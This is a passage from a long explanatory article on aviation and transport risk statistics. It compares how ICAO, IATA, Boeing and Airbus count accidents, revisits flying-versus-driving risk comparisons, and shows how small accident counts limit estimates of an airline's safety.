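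Boeing's list for 2025 has five other events in which someone was seriously hurt but the aircraft wasn't damaged. In one, a United Airlines jet stopped abruptly while taxiing in Phoenix. None of the five is on IATA's list of 51 accidents.

The other difference is the cost of repairs. IATA requires major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, unless the aircraft is a write-off. ICAO's definition has no cost threshold. In November 2025, lightning struck a Skymark Airlines 737 near Sapporo and caused damage that Boeing lists as substantial. The event isn't on IATA's list, probably because the repairs cost too little.

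Under a cost threshold, $500,000 of damage counts as an accident for an old turboprop worth $4 million but not for a new jet worth $50 million. IATA also hasn't adjusted the $1 million figure for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies. IATA argues that this hides some of the improvement in safety. It represents airlines and benefits from that argument, but the reasoning is sound for expensive aircraft.

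ICAO and IATA agree more closely on trends than on totals. ICAO (2025) counted 66 accidents in 2023 and 95 in 2024, while IATA counted 42 and 54. ICAO's count was about 1.6 to 1.8 times IATA's in each year from 2023 to 2025, but both counts rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Either series can therefore show whether accidents are becoming more common.

### Three, four or eight fatal accidents

The table shows which fatal accidents in 2025 each organisation counted. The ICAO column is inferred from ICAO's total of 387 deaths. The first three accidents account for 375 of them, and the crash in Honduras fits the remaining 12.

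| Accident | Deaths aboard | Deaths elsewhere | ICAO | IATA | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air India jet, Ahmedabad | 241 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| PSA Airlines jet and Army helicopter, near Washington | 64 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Angara Airlines turboprop, Russia | 48 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| LANHSA turboprop, Honduras | 12 or 13 | 0 | Probably | Yes | No |
| UPS cargo jet, Louisville | 3 | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |
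| ACT Airlines cargo jet, Hong Kong | 0 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two turboprops flown by African operators | 25 or 26 | 0 | No | Yes, as two | No |

ICAO's four accidents and Airbus's three have only the collision near Washington in common. ICAO counts only scheduled flights, which excludes the two cargo jets that Boeing lists as charters. Airbus counts only jets, which excludes all four turboprops. IATA includes both the charters and the turboprops. In its data, turboprops made fewer than a tenth of the flights but had half of the fatal accidents.

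Like Boeing, Airbus leaves out the Air India crash until investigators classify its cause. The four accidents that Airbus describes for 2025 killed 343 people, 260 of them in the Air India crash. Airbus's count for 2025 could rise to four in a later edition.

The written definitions don't always match how accidents are classified. Airbus defines a fatal accident as one in which somebody is "fatally or seriously injured", but it classes a jet crash in Toronto as nonfatal, although Boeing lists two serious injuries. IATA writes that an event must meet all of its criteria, including both major damage and a death. Since 43 of its 51 accidents killed nobody, it must accept either major damage or a death.

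Counts that include more types of flights give higher death tolls. The Aviation Safety Network, which tracks a broader range, recorded 548 deaths in 2025, according to Mexico Business News.

### Deaths outside the aircraft

In 2023, IATA expanded its definition of a fatal accident to include accidents that kill only people on the ground or in another aircraft. Under the old definition, it would have counted seven fatal accidents in 2025, because the cargo jet accident in Hong Kong killed nobody aboard. IATA still counts deaths aboard (394 in 2025) separately from deaths elsewhere (35), and uses only deaths aboard to calculate its fatality risk.

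ICAO's rate of 78 deaths per billion passengers for 2025 includes people who weren't passengers, so it overstates a passenger's risk of dying. The 387 deaths it counts include 19 people on the ground in Ahmedabad, as Flight Safety Foundation notes, and apparently the three soldiers in the helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington. Leaving out those 22 people would lower the rate to about 74, which would still include crew.

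Whether a count includes people killed outside the aircraft matters most for cargo flights. In Boeing's figures for 2016–2025, accidents on passenger flights killed 1,099 people aboard and 18 outside, while accidents on cargo flights killed 16 aboard and 48 outside. A count of deaths aboard therefore includes almost everyone killed in passenger accidents but only a quarter of those killed in cargo accidents. The passenger figures leave out the Air India crash, which would roughly double the number killed outside the aircraft in passenger accidents.

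### Deliberate acts

Airbus and Boeing exclude sabotage, terrorism and military attacks from their accident figures. IATA puts deliberate violence in a separate "non-operational" category because it considers violence a security matter. In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. IATA's safety report for that year discusses the loss, but the shootdown wasn't an operational accident under its definitions.

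It makes sense to separate attacks from accidents when an engineer wants to know whether a new cockpit warning prevents crashes, because an aircraft hit by a missile provides no evidence about that. Attacks also depend on wars and airport security, so their past frequency may be a poor guide to the future. But a passenger who wants to know the chance of dying on a flight has no reason to exclude them.

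Savage's air rate covers 474 passenger deaths in 2000–2009 but excludes the 213 passengers killed by hijackers on four airliners on September 11, 2001. Including them would raise the rate from 0.065 to 0.094 deaths per billion passenger miles. Buses would then be about 15% deadlier per passenger mile than airliners, instead of about 65%, though the bus rate would still exclude victims of crime.

### The count for a passenger, a regulator and a bystander

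To judge their own risk, passengers need the number of people killed on flights like theirs, including by deliberate acts. Only two of the eight fatal accidents in 2025, near Washington and in Ahmedabad, involved passenger jets. None of the published totals matches that count. ICAO's total of four fatal accidents includes turboprops, and two of the three in Airbus's total were cargo flights. Passengers on small turboprops need a separate count, which would look much worse.

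An aviation regulator can learn more from all 85 accidents ICAO counted than from the four fatal ones alone. Many of the 85 caused little harm, but a tail striking the runway or a passenger thrown against the ceiling may reveal a problem before it kills someone.

A railway regulator needs figures for deaths outside trains as well as inside them. In the United States, level-crossing deaths fell from 927 in 1975 to 260 in 2010, while trespasser deaths rose slightly, from 432 to 451. Passenger deaths were 8 and 3 in those years, so a count limited to passengers would have missed both changes.

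For bystanders, the relevant deaths are those outside the vehicle, and passenger miles don't measure their exposure. Savage divides deaths at rail crossings by the number of registered road vehicles, which gives about one death per million vehicles in 2009. This is closer to a driver's own risk than a rate per passenger mile, although a driver who crosses a busy line twice a day faces more risk than one who never crosses a line.

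## Flying, driving or taking the train: comparing a traveller's options

In the late 1980s, the most widely quoted US death rates were 0.6 per billion miles for airlines and 24 for roads, which made driving look 40 times as dangerous as flying. *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?* (Evans, Frick and Schwing, 1990) gave three reasons why someone choosing between a flight and a drive should not rely on those figures. The road rate included all deaths, even those of pedestrians, per vehicle mile, while the airline rate included only passenger deaths per passenger mile. Drivers who could have flown mostly use rural interstates, which are safer than the average road. And drivers differ greatly in their risk of a fatal crash, whereas everyone on an airliner runs about the same risk.

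### The exchange in *Risk Analysis*

The article appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* and drew two replies a year later. It started from the road deaths of 1987 and estimated how much each characteristic of the driver, car and road changed the risk. According to Ladkin, drivers over the legal alcohol limit died at more than ten times the rate of sober drivers. Going without a seat belt doubled the rate, as did driving a light car instead of a heavy one. Rural interstates had about half the average rate. Multiplying these factors gives very different rates for different drivers.

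| Group | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|
| Everyone who died on the roads | 24 |
| Average car driver, all roads | 12.6 |
| Average car driver, rural interstates | about 6.7 |
| Sober, belted 40-year-old in a heavy car, rural interstates | 0.8 |
| Drunk, unbelted 18-year-old man in a light car, average roads | 931 |

The last two rates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Both depend on the assumption that the factors don't interact, so the figure for the teenager would be wrong if, say, alcohol impairs new drivers more than experienced ones.

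Evans and colleagues concluded that the careful 40-year-old was slightly less likely to die in 600 miles of interstate driving than on an airline trip of the same length. The distance at which driving and flying carry equal risk is called the indifference distance:

indifference distance = risk of the flight or flights ÷ risk of driving one mile

The exact break-even distance for the careful driver was 602 miles, beyond which flying is safer than driving. This implies a risk of about 484 deaths per billion airline trips (602 × 0.804).

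Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991), in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving*, replied that the risk of an airline trip depends on the number of flights. Evans and colleagues had already treated that risk as the same whatever the trip's length. But their average trip was 880 miles and the average flight 551, so each trip included about 1.6 flights. A nonstop passenger takes off and lands only once, and so runs less risk than average. Sivak and colleagues estimated about 244 deaths per billion passengers on a single flight. This cut the careful driver's indifference distance, at which driving and flying are equally risky, to 303 miles for a nonstop flight, compared with 606 miles with one connection and 909 with two.

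Counting flights instead of trips explains only part of that drop. Dividing 602 miles by 1.6 gives 376, so Sivak and colleagues must also have used a lower death rate for airlines.

Barnett replied that the airline figures combined jets with turboprops and piston-engined aircraft, which crashed much more often. For jets alone, Barnett put the risk at 1 in 9.9 million per flight, or 101 per billion. That gives the careful driver an indifference distance of 126 miles, which Barnett rounded to about 130. Flying hardly saves any time over that distance. A 600-mile drive was about five times as risky as the jet flight, even for this driver.

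The 1990 result therefore arose partly because Evans and colleagues compared a very narrow group of drivers with a broad group of flights. A traveller careful enough to wear a seat belt and stay sober can also choose a nonstop jet. Still, neither reply undermines Evans and colleagues' point that a single death rate for "driving" describes hardly anybody. Sivak and colleagues calculated an indifference distance of 37 miles for an average driver, about an eighth of the careful driver's.

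### How far the indifference distance has fallen

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, Sivak and Flannagan repeated the calculation in American Scientist, this time for an average driver. They used domestic flights by ten major US airlines from 1992 to 2001, including the four hijacked flights but not the airlines' commuter affiliates. The working has three steps:

1. Risk of one flight: 433 passenger deaths ÷ (54,061,237 flights × 101.9 passengers per flight) = 78.6 per billion.
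2. Risk of driving one kilometre: 1,511 driver deaths on rural interstates in 2000 ÷ 345 billion kilometres = 4.4 per billion.
3. Indifference distance: 78.6 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 18 kilometres, or 11 miles.

Each connection adds another 18 kilometres. Over 1,157 kilometres, the length of an average flight, driving was about 65 times as risky as flying. For the two to be equally risky, attacks on the scale of September 11 would have had to happen about once a month throughout the decade.

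The 232 passengers who died on the hijacked aircraft made up more than half of the total. Without them, the indifference distance would have been about 8 kilometres. Counting deliberate acts more than doubles the distance, but both distances are too short for anyone to fly.

The figure fell from 303 miles in 1991 to 11 miles in 2003 mostly because the two numbers are for different drivers. For an average driver, it fell from 37 miles to 11. Driving on rural interstates had become only slightly more dangerous (driver deaths rose from 6.7 to 7.1 per billion miles), so nearly all of that second fall came from safer flying.

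Updating the comparison requires a new risk estimate for each side. For flying, Embry-Riddle's rate for US airlines comes to one death per 97 million boardings, or 10.3 per billion.

The road figure is less precise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2025) gives 1,846 deaths on rural interstates in 2024, including passengers, truck drivers, motorcyclists and pedestrians. Cars and other light vehicles covered 197.6 billion miles on those roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics 2024* (2026). The death rate for light-vehicle drivers therefore can't be higher than 9.3 per billion miles, the rate if all 1,846 people had been driving light vehicles. If drivers made up 48% of the deaths, as they did on all US roads, the rate would be about 4.5.

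The indifference distance for an average driver is therefore between 1.1 and 2.3 miles. The airline figure is based on very few crashes, but even if the true risk of flying were five times as high, the distance would stay below 12 miles.

The worldwide risk per boarding that MIT News reports is about seven times the figure for US airlines. Comparing it with the risk of driving on American interstates would make little sense, because many of the passengers it covers live in countries with more dangerous roads.

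The next table keeps the careful 40-year-old's risk at the 1987 rate of 0.804 per billion miles and changes only the airline figure. The last two distances are new calculations.

| Airline figure | Deaths per billion | Indifference distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline trips, Evans and colleagues | 484 | 602 |
| Single flights, Sivak and colleagues | 244 | 303 |
| Jet flights only, Barnett | 101 | 126 |
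| Ten major airlines, 1992–2001 | 78.6 | 98 |
| US airlines, recent | 10.3 | 13 |

Roads and cars have also become safer since 1987. *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, an article in the trucking magazine CCJ, reports an early estimate of 11 deaths per billion vehicle miles on all US roads, less than half the 1987 rate. If the careful driver's risk has fallen in proportion, the indifference distance is about 28 miles for a nonstop flight and 56 miles with one connection. Flying on a US airline is now safer than driving for almost any trip where both are options, even for the kind of driver who did best in 1990.

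As in 1987, some drivers today are much safer than average. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports that 89% of front-seat occupants in rural areas wore seat belts in a 2024 survey, yet half of the vehicle occupants who died there were unbelted. This suggests that unbelted people died at about eight times the rate of belted ones. Belts can't explain the whole difference, since people who don't wear them may also drink more or drive faster, and the survey covered only daytime. Risk also varies by route. Rural roads as a whole had 15.6 deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, more than twice the 6.8 on rural interstates.

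### Adding the trips to airports and stations

In *Traffic Safety in Broader Contexts* (1991), Evans disputed the claim, sometimes made to airline passengers, that the drive to the airport was the most dangerous part of their journey. The claim was true of drunk teenage drivers, but drivers of the same ages as airline passengers were less likely to die on the way to the airport than on the flight. On the 1990 figures, the drive would have had to be about 50 miles long to match the risk of an average airline trip.

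The saying that the drive to the airport is more dangerous than the flight has become true as airlines have become safer. At the recent US average of 5.3 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and light trucks, driving two miles carries as much risk of death as a flight, and a 20-mile drive to the airport carries about ten times as much.

Sivak and Flannagan left out the drive to the airport and the local roads a motorist uses to reach the interstate, because the two may carry about the same risk. Leaving out equal risks can greatly exaggerate the ratio of the two options' risks, though it doesn't change which option is safer. A 400-mile interstate drive is about 170 to 360 times as risky as a nonstop flight. Adding 40 miles on ordinary roads to both journeys lowers the ratio to between 9 and 18, because those 40 miles make up about 95% of the flyer's total risk.

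The same arithmetic can change whether flying or taking the train is safer. At Savage's rate of 0.43 passenger deaths per billion miles on intercity and commuter trains in 2000–2009, a 200-mile train journey carries a risk of death of 86 per billion, about eight times that of a flight. If the flyer also travels 20 miles by car at each end, and the train passenger travels two miles by taxi at each end, the totals are about 222 per billion for the flight and 107 for the train. For someone living next to the airport, flying would be safer.

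Andrew Evans (a British transport researcher, not the Evans of the 1990 article) and Addison measured this effect for trains in *Interactions Between Rail and Road Safety in Great Britain* (2009). They took 5,749 rail journeys from the National Travel Survey of 1999–2001 and added up the risk of every stage from door to door.

| Stage of an average rail journey | Distance (km) | Traveller deaths per billion km | Traveller deaths per billion journeys |
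|---|---|---|---|
| Main train | 44.7 | 0.28 | 12.5 |
| Walking | 0.9 | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| Car or taxi | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | varies | 2.2 |
| Total | 50.4 | | 58.4 |

Less than a kilometre of walking accounted for 65% of the risk, and the trains for 21%. Driving the whole distance would have caused 136 deaths per billion journeys. The car was about ten times as dangerous as the train per kilometre, but only 2.3 times as dangerous for the complete journey. Including deaths among other people, such as pedestrians hit by cars and people at level crossings, lowers this ratio only slightly, to 2.2.

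At these rates, the train is safer than the car as long as the traveller walks less than about 58 metres per kilometre of route. Each kilometre by train instead of car avoids about 2.4 deaths per billion travellers, and each kilometre on foot adds 41.7. The limit is therefore about 2.9 kilometres of walking on a 50-kilometre journey and about 580 metres on a 10-kilometre one. On a 400-kilometre journey with average trips to and from the station, the car would be about seven times as dangerous as the train, or somewhat less if most of the drive is on motorways.

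Evans and Addison recognised that the average pedestrian may be the wrong comparison for a rail passenger. People aged 70 or over had nearly four times the average risk per kilometre on foot but did only 3% of the rail travel. Walking between midnight and 6 a.m., when few trains run, was 21 times as dangerous as average. If rail users' risk on foot were a quarter lower than average, the car would be 2.8 times as dangerous as the train, door to door. If instead their risk in a car were a quarter lower, the ratio would be 1.8. The train is safer in both cases, but by much less than in the usual tables.

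### Road deaths after September 11, 2001

In the last three months of 2001, US airlines carried 18% fewer passengers than a year earlier. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) examined whether some people who would have flown drove instead, and whether more people died on the roads as a result.

Americans certainly drove more after the September 11 attacks. From January to August 2001, they drove 0.9% more miles than in the same months of 2000, and from October to December they drove 2.8% more. On rural interstates, the year-on-year increase rose from about 1% to 5.2%. The extra driving faded after about a year. In each of those 12 months, there were more fatal crashes than in Gigerenzer's baseline.

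That baseline was the average for the same month in 1996–2000, plus nine crashes, because the first eight months of 2001 had been slightly above average. There were 317 more fatal crashes than the baseline in late 2001 and 1,188 more from January to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per crash, this amounts to 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of people aboard the four hijacked aircraft.

Sivak and Flannagan got a very different answer for the first three months. They estimated expected deaths by extending the trend between early 2000 and early 2001, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004).

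| Estimate | Expected deaths based on | Extra deaths, October–December 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer's first estimate | Average for 1996–2000 | 353 |
| Gigerenzer's later estimate | The same average plus nine crashes a month | about 336 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | Trend from 2000 to 2001 | 1,018 |

The 353 comes from Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, and the 336 is the 317 crashes multiplied by 1.06. The estimates all use the same road deaths, so they differ because of how many deaths each expected in a normal autumn. Sivak and Flannagan's surplus was 9% above their projection, so the projection must have been about 11,300 deaths. Gigerenzer's first baseline was 665 deaths higher, and that difference of about 6% changed the estimate almost threefold.

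The disagreement probably comes from the autumn of 2000. Road deaths in January to August 2001 were almost exactly at the five-year average. If a projection from those months puts autumn deaths 6% below average, the last quarter of 2000 must have been unusually safe compared with the rest of that year. In that case, 1,018 is too high if the safe quarter was luck, and 353 is too low if it was the start of a lasting improvement.

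The five-year average seems the better choice, because one unusual autumn affects it less. But it doesn't make the early surplus look remarkable. The 317 extra crashes average about 106 a month, while the largest departure from the average in 1996–2000 was typically about 115. Gigerenzer's case therefore depends mainly on the surplus lasting 12 months in a row and ending when the extra driving did.

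The locations of the extra deaths cast more doubt on the idea that the victims were driving instead of flying. Of the extra deaths Sivak and Flannagan estimated, 45% were on local roads. Travel on rural interstates rose 4% more than expected, but deaths there rose only 1% more. In 2000, 1,511 drivers died on those roads, so 1% of a normal quarter's deaths is about four drivers. The University of Michigan also reports that pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths, and few of them can have been on an interstate.

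A rough calculation suggests the same. The ten major airlines carried about 138 million passengers in an average quarter of 1992–2001. If 18% of them had each driven alone for the length of an average flight, about 126 more drivers would have died at the rural interstate rate. Even at the death rate for all US roads, then about 15 per billion vehicle miles, the number would be about 270. Both figures are below the lowest estimate in the table, even though they count many people as driving alone who would have shared a car or stayed at home.

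So most of the 1,018 deaths, and probably some of the 353, need another explanation. Sivak and Flannagan suggested that many people replaced their flights with leisure trips closer to home, often with their families. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of Gigerenzer's first estimate, objects more generally that national totals can't show whether the people who died had given up a flight. Researchers would have to look at individual deaths to find out.

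Travellers had reasons besides fear to avoid airports. In *The impact of the September 11th security fee and passenger wait time*, Rossiter and Dresner (2004) concluded that the new fee and the longer waits both moved travellers onto the roads, and that the waits probably had the greater effect. A policy of reassuring people about terrorism would therefore address only part of the shift to driving, because it wouldn't shorten security queues.

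The effect also depends on what other options people have. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they also drove less, and fatal road crashes fell. Gigerenzer suggests this may be because Spain had less of a car culture than the United States, better public transport and longer experience of terrorism. These are plausible guesses, but comparing only two countries can't show how much each one mattered.

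### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly free on an adult's lap. Pilots, regulators and paediatricians agree that a properly fastened child seat is safer, but if a rule required one, most parents would have to buy another ticket. Some would drive instead, so the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated the benefit as follows:

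1. Children under two made about 6.5 million airline boardings a year. At the average risk for 1982–2001, 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, about 1.8 of them would die each year.
2. About 30% of airline deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived. Only there could a child seat help, which leaves 0.54 deaths.
3. In those crashes, the researchers assumed that a child on a lap had 1.25 times the average passenger's risk and a child in a seat had half of it. Seats would therefore save 0.75 × 0.54 ≈ 0.4 lives a year.

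To estimate the risk of driving instead, they assumed that families of three would drive 300 miles for each boarding they gave up. They used the driver factors from Evans and colleagues' 1990 article to estimate these families' risk at 0.3 times the national average, since a parent with a baby in the car is probably sober and about 30. On these assumptions, if every family switched, about 13 more people would die on the roads each year and five or six fewer in the air. The rule would therefore do more harm than good if more than 5.4% of families switched.

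That threshold depends heavily on how safely parents drive. It would be about 1% if they were no safer than the average driver and about 12% if they had a fifth of the average risk. Newman and colleagues settled on 5 to 10% and considered anything above 15% unlikely. They didn't try to estimate how many families would drive. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the NTSB both wanted the rule. The Academy had said that no data supported the worry that families would drive instead, and the NTSB thought the FAA's estimate of how many would switch was too high.

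In 1995, the FAA estimated that about 20% of families would switch to driving, which implied 82 additional deaths over ten years. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) used lower figures. The average party was 2.2 people plus an infant, so a ticket for the infant would raise the party's fares by 45%. The FAA assumed that fewer families would switch on longer trips.

| Trip length (miles) | Families assumed to switch | Extra driving over ten years (billion vehicle miles) |
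|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 500–749 | 22% | 1.6 |
| 750–999 | 15% | 1.9 |
| 1,000–1,499 | 5% | 0.9 |
| All families flying with infants | 14% | 6.4 |

At 11.3 deaths per billion vehicle miles, the extra driving would kill 72 people in ten years, while the FAA expected the rule to save at most one infant. The agency found only three deaths since late 1979 that a child seat could have prevented, in crashes at Denver in 1987, Sioux City in 1989 and Charlotte in 1994. A single crash can prove little. At Denver, one baby held on a lap died after hitting a bulkhead, but another, six weeks old, was the only passenger without any injury.

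The percentages in the table are assumptions, and the evidence for them is weak. The FAA cited research in which a 1% rise in short-haul fares cut demand for air travel by 1.74%. But that figure includes people who would cancel the trip rather than drive, and they would not add to road deaths. The FAA acknowledged that researchers had not firmly established how many people switch from air to road when fares rise.

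The road death rate also seems to contain a mistake. The FAA multiplied it by 0.53 to allow for safer driving by families, citing Newman and colleagues. In their article, 0.53 is the factor for rural interstates, which the FAA had already allowed for by using interstate data. Their factors for a sober driver aged about 30 multiply to 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6). Using 0.42 would lower the 72 deaths to about 57, which would not change the conclusion.

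The conclusion is hard to overturn because the rule's benefit is so small. If 14% of families switching to driving causes 72 deaths, then 0.2% switching would cause one, cancelling the one life the rule would save. With recent airline and road death rates, Newman and colleagues' calculation gives a similar threshold of about 0.15%. In 2003 a supporter of the rule could reasonably have argued that fewer than 5% of families would drive. Airlines are now safer, so child seats would prevent fewer deaths, and a supporter would have to argue that almost no families would drive.

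Neither calculation gives much weight to injuries. Child seats would prevent some injuries in turbulence, but the FAA estimated that extra driving would cause about 1,400 additional serious injuries over ten years. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Collective Wisdom*, notes that a lack of data on injuries and exposure makes it harder to judge the policy.

The rule would not be good value even if nobody drove instead of flying. Newman and colleagues estimate that, at $200 for each child's round trip, it would cost about $1.3 billion per death prevented.

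Safety measures on British railways can also raise fares and lead some passengers to drive instead. Evans and Addison considered an expensive safety system that cut passenger deaths on trains by 10% and raised fares by 5%. About 15 million of a billion rail journeys would move to cars, and the extra road deaths would cancel the benefit. A broader set of measures that cut all rail deaths by 10% and raised fares by 0.5% would save about 3.2 lives per billion journeys, compared with 3.3 if nobody switched to driving. About 39% of rail passengers couldn't switch because they had no car or no driving licence, which limited the extra road deaths in both cases.

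Protecting infants on flights without raising fares gives families no new reason to drive. The FAA's 1995 analysis found that letting parents use an empty neighbouring seat would work far better than a compulsory ticket. This costs the airline little, although it can't help on a full flight. Deborah Hersman, then head of the NTSB, wanted airlines to ask about children under two when customers booked online, and to make booking a place for a child seat as clear as buying any other ticket. Parents who can't afford that ticket could still fly with the child on a lap. For a family that will fly anyway, the risk of driving is irrelevant, and a child seat is the safer choice.

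## How far rare airline crashes allow narrow comparisons

Someone about to board an American airline's jet would ideally use the crash rate for that kind of flight. But IATA counted only eight fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, and narrowing the group to jets, then to American airlines, leaves fewer accidents from which to calculate a rate.

| Group | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Yearly averages that fit the count |
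|---|---|---|
| All airliners | 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| Jets | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| Passenger jets | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| Passenger jets of US airlines | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

The last column shows the range of long-run averages consistent with each count at 95% confidence. For all airliners, the highest average is 4.6 times the lowest. For the passenger jets of US airlines, it is 220 times the lowest, so the single collision near Washington is consistent with anything from one fatal accident every 40 years to more than five a year. Excluding turboprops and cargo flights made the group a better match for the passenger's flight, but it also removed nearly all the evidence about how often such flights crash.

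### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics needs some measure of "reliable". For rare events that happen independently, statisticians usually use the Poisson model, which also gives the ranges in the table. If an airline makes n flights, each with the same small probability p of a fatal crash, the expected number of crashes is λ = np. The chance of exactly k crashes is:

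P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). If an airline's expected number of crashes in a decade is one, it has a 37% chance of having none, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of more. Four equally safe airlines could easily end the decade with quite different records.

For no crashes at all, the formula shrinks to e^(−np). To find the highest crash rate that a clean record leaves plausible, one sets this chance at 5% and solves for p:

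1. e^(−np) = 0.05
2. np = ln 20 ≈ 3
3. p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n flights without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3 in n, a result called the rule of three.

Heron Air, an invented airline, has made 200,000 flights a year for ten years without a fatal crash. The 95% upper limit on its fatal crash rate is 3 in 2 million flights, or 1 in 667,000. The worldwide rate for 2021–2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, so Heron's record doesn't rule out a rate eight times the world average. To show with 95% confidence that it beats that average, Heron would need about 17 million flights without a fatal crash, which would take 84 years at its present size. Its true rate is probably far below the upper limit, but its record alone can't establish that.

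If a rival of the same size had one fatal crash in the same decade that Heron had none, that would be poor evidence that Heron is safer, because a single crash between two equally safe airlines would still leave one with a worse record.

### How one event moves a small record

The Poisson model suits crashes much better than deaths, because people on the same train or aircraft tend to die together. In Savage's figures, 58 US rail passengers died in 1993, five in 1994 and none in 1995, although the distance passengers travelled hardly changed. Most of the 1993 victims died in one derailment near Mobile, Alabama. Deaths averaged 11 a year from 1983 to 1993, and if passengers had died independently at that rate, a year with 58 deaths would almost never occur.

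Savage smooths these figures with an 11-year average centred on each year, but the 1993 derailment still makes train travel appear to become more dangerous in 1988 and about twice as safe in 1999. The average rises from 0.54 to 0.88 deaths per billion passenger miles between 1987 and 1988, because the 11 years around 1988 are the first to include 1993. It falls from 0.72 to 0.37 between 1998 and 1999, because the 11 years around 1999 no longer include 1993.

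Concorde is the best-known case in aviation. The supersonic airliner had carried passengers since 1976 without killing any, so no form of travel could have a lower death rate per mile or per flight. On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed just after takeoff from Paris, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground. The fleet had made only about 80,000 flights, so this one crash raised its rate from zero to about 12.5 fatal crashes per million flights. That was about 45 times the rate for US airlines in 1991–2000, which was 0.28 per million in Savage's data.

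Neither figure was very reliable. By the rule of three, Concorde's clean record over 80,000 flights was consistent with a rate of up to 37 fatal crashes per million flights. An aircraft as safe as the average US airliner would have had a 98% chance of the same record, so the record hardly distinguished Concorde from other airliners. The crash was stronger evidence of a difference, since such an aircraft would have had only about a 2% chance of one. But one crash in that many flights is consistent with any rate from 0.3 to 70 per million, and the low end is close to the average airliner's rate.

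Some current statistics are based on even fewer accidents. IATA's accident rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, rose from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025. The 2025 rate is based on four accidents in roughly 62,000 flights, so reporting it to two decimal places makes it look far more certain than it is.

### Pooling a small record with a larger one

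Heron's own crash rate of zero is too optimistic, and the world average ignores everything Heron has done. Partial pooling gives a figure between the two. One simple version treats each airline as if it had an additional record that matches the larger group:

estimated rate = (crashes + a) ÷ (flights + b)

The ratio a ÷ b is the larger group's rate, and the size of b determines how much weight that group gets. The results below use the worldwide figures, a = 1 and b = 5.6 million.

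| Airline's own record | Own rate per million flights | Partly pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes in 2 million flights | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 crash in 2 million flights | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| No crashes in 20 million flights | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 crashes in 20 million flights | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A first crash would double Heron's estimate from 0.13 to 0.26, whereas its raw rate would jump from zero to nearly three times the world average of 0.18. The estimate for the airline with ten crashes in 20 million flights stays close to its raw rate because that airline has enough data to outweigh the pooled data.

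Unless there are enough airlines to estimate b, it has to be chosen by judgement. It should be small if the airlines' rates differ by much more than chance would produce, so that each airline's own record counts for more, and large if the rates hardly differ.

Pooling also assumes that the small group resembles the larger one. If Concorde had been pooled with the US airlines of the 1990s, its estimated rate would have risen only from 0.27 to 0.54 per million after the crash. That estimate is steadier but probably too low. Concorde took off much faster than other airliners, and its tyres had burst or deflated dozens of times before 2000, several times puncturing a fuel tank. Investigators blamed a burst tyre and a ruptured tank for the Paris crash. That history was a good reason not to treat Concorde as an average jet, regardless of its crash record.

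### Barnett and Reig Torra's country groups

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra pooled airlines worldwide in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). They found one passenger death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017, according to MIT News' *Study*. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports a 42% reduction in risk. The figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

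The longer trend is more convincing than the latest change, because no single crash could produce a decline that lasts half a century. The risk was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, about 39 times the recent level, and it has roughly halved every decade. Raw death counts from the aviation data company Cirium show a similar decline, from an average of 680 passengers killed a year in the 2000s to 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in the five years to 2024.

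Barnett and Reig Torra also divided the world into three groups of countries according to their safety records.

| Group | Members | Death risk per boarding, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | United States, European Union, other European states (including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Montenegro), Australia, Canada, China, Israel, Japan, New Zealand | About 1 in 80 million |
| Middle | Bahrain, Bosnia, Brazil, Brunei, Chile, Hong Kong, India, Jordan, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | About 1 in 80 million |
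| Remaining | Every other country | About 1 in 2.2 million |

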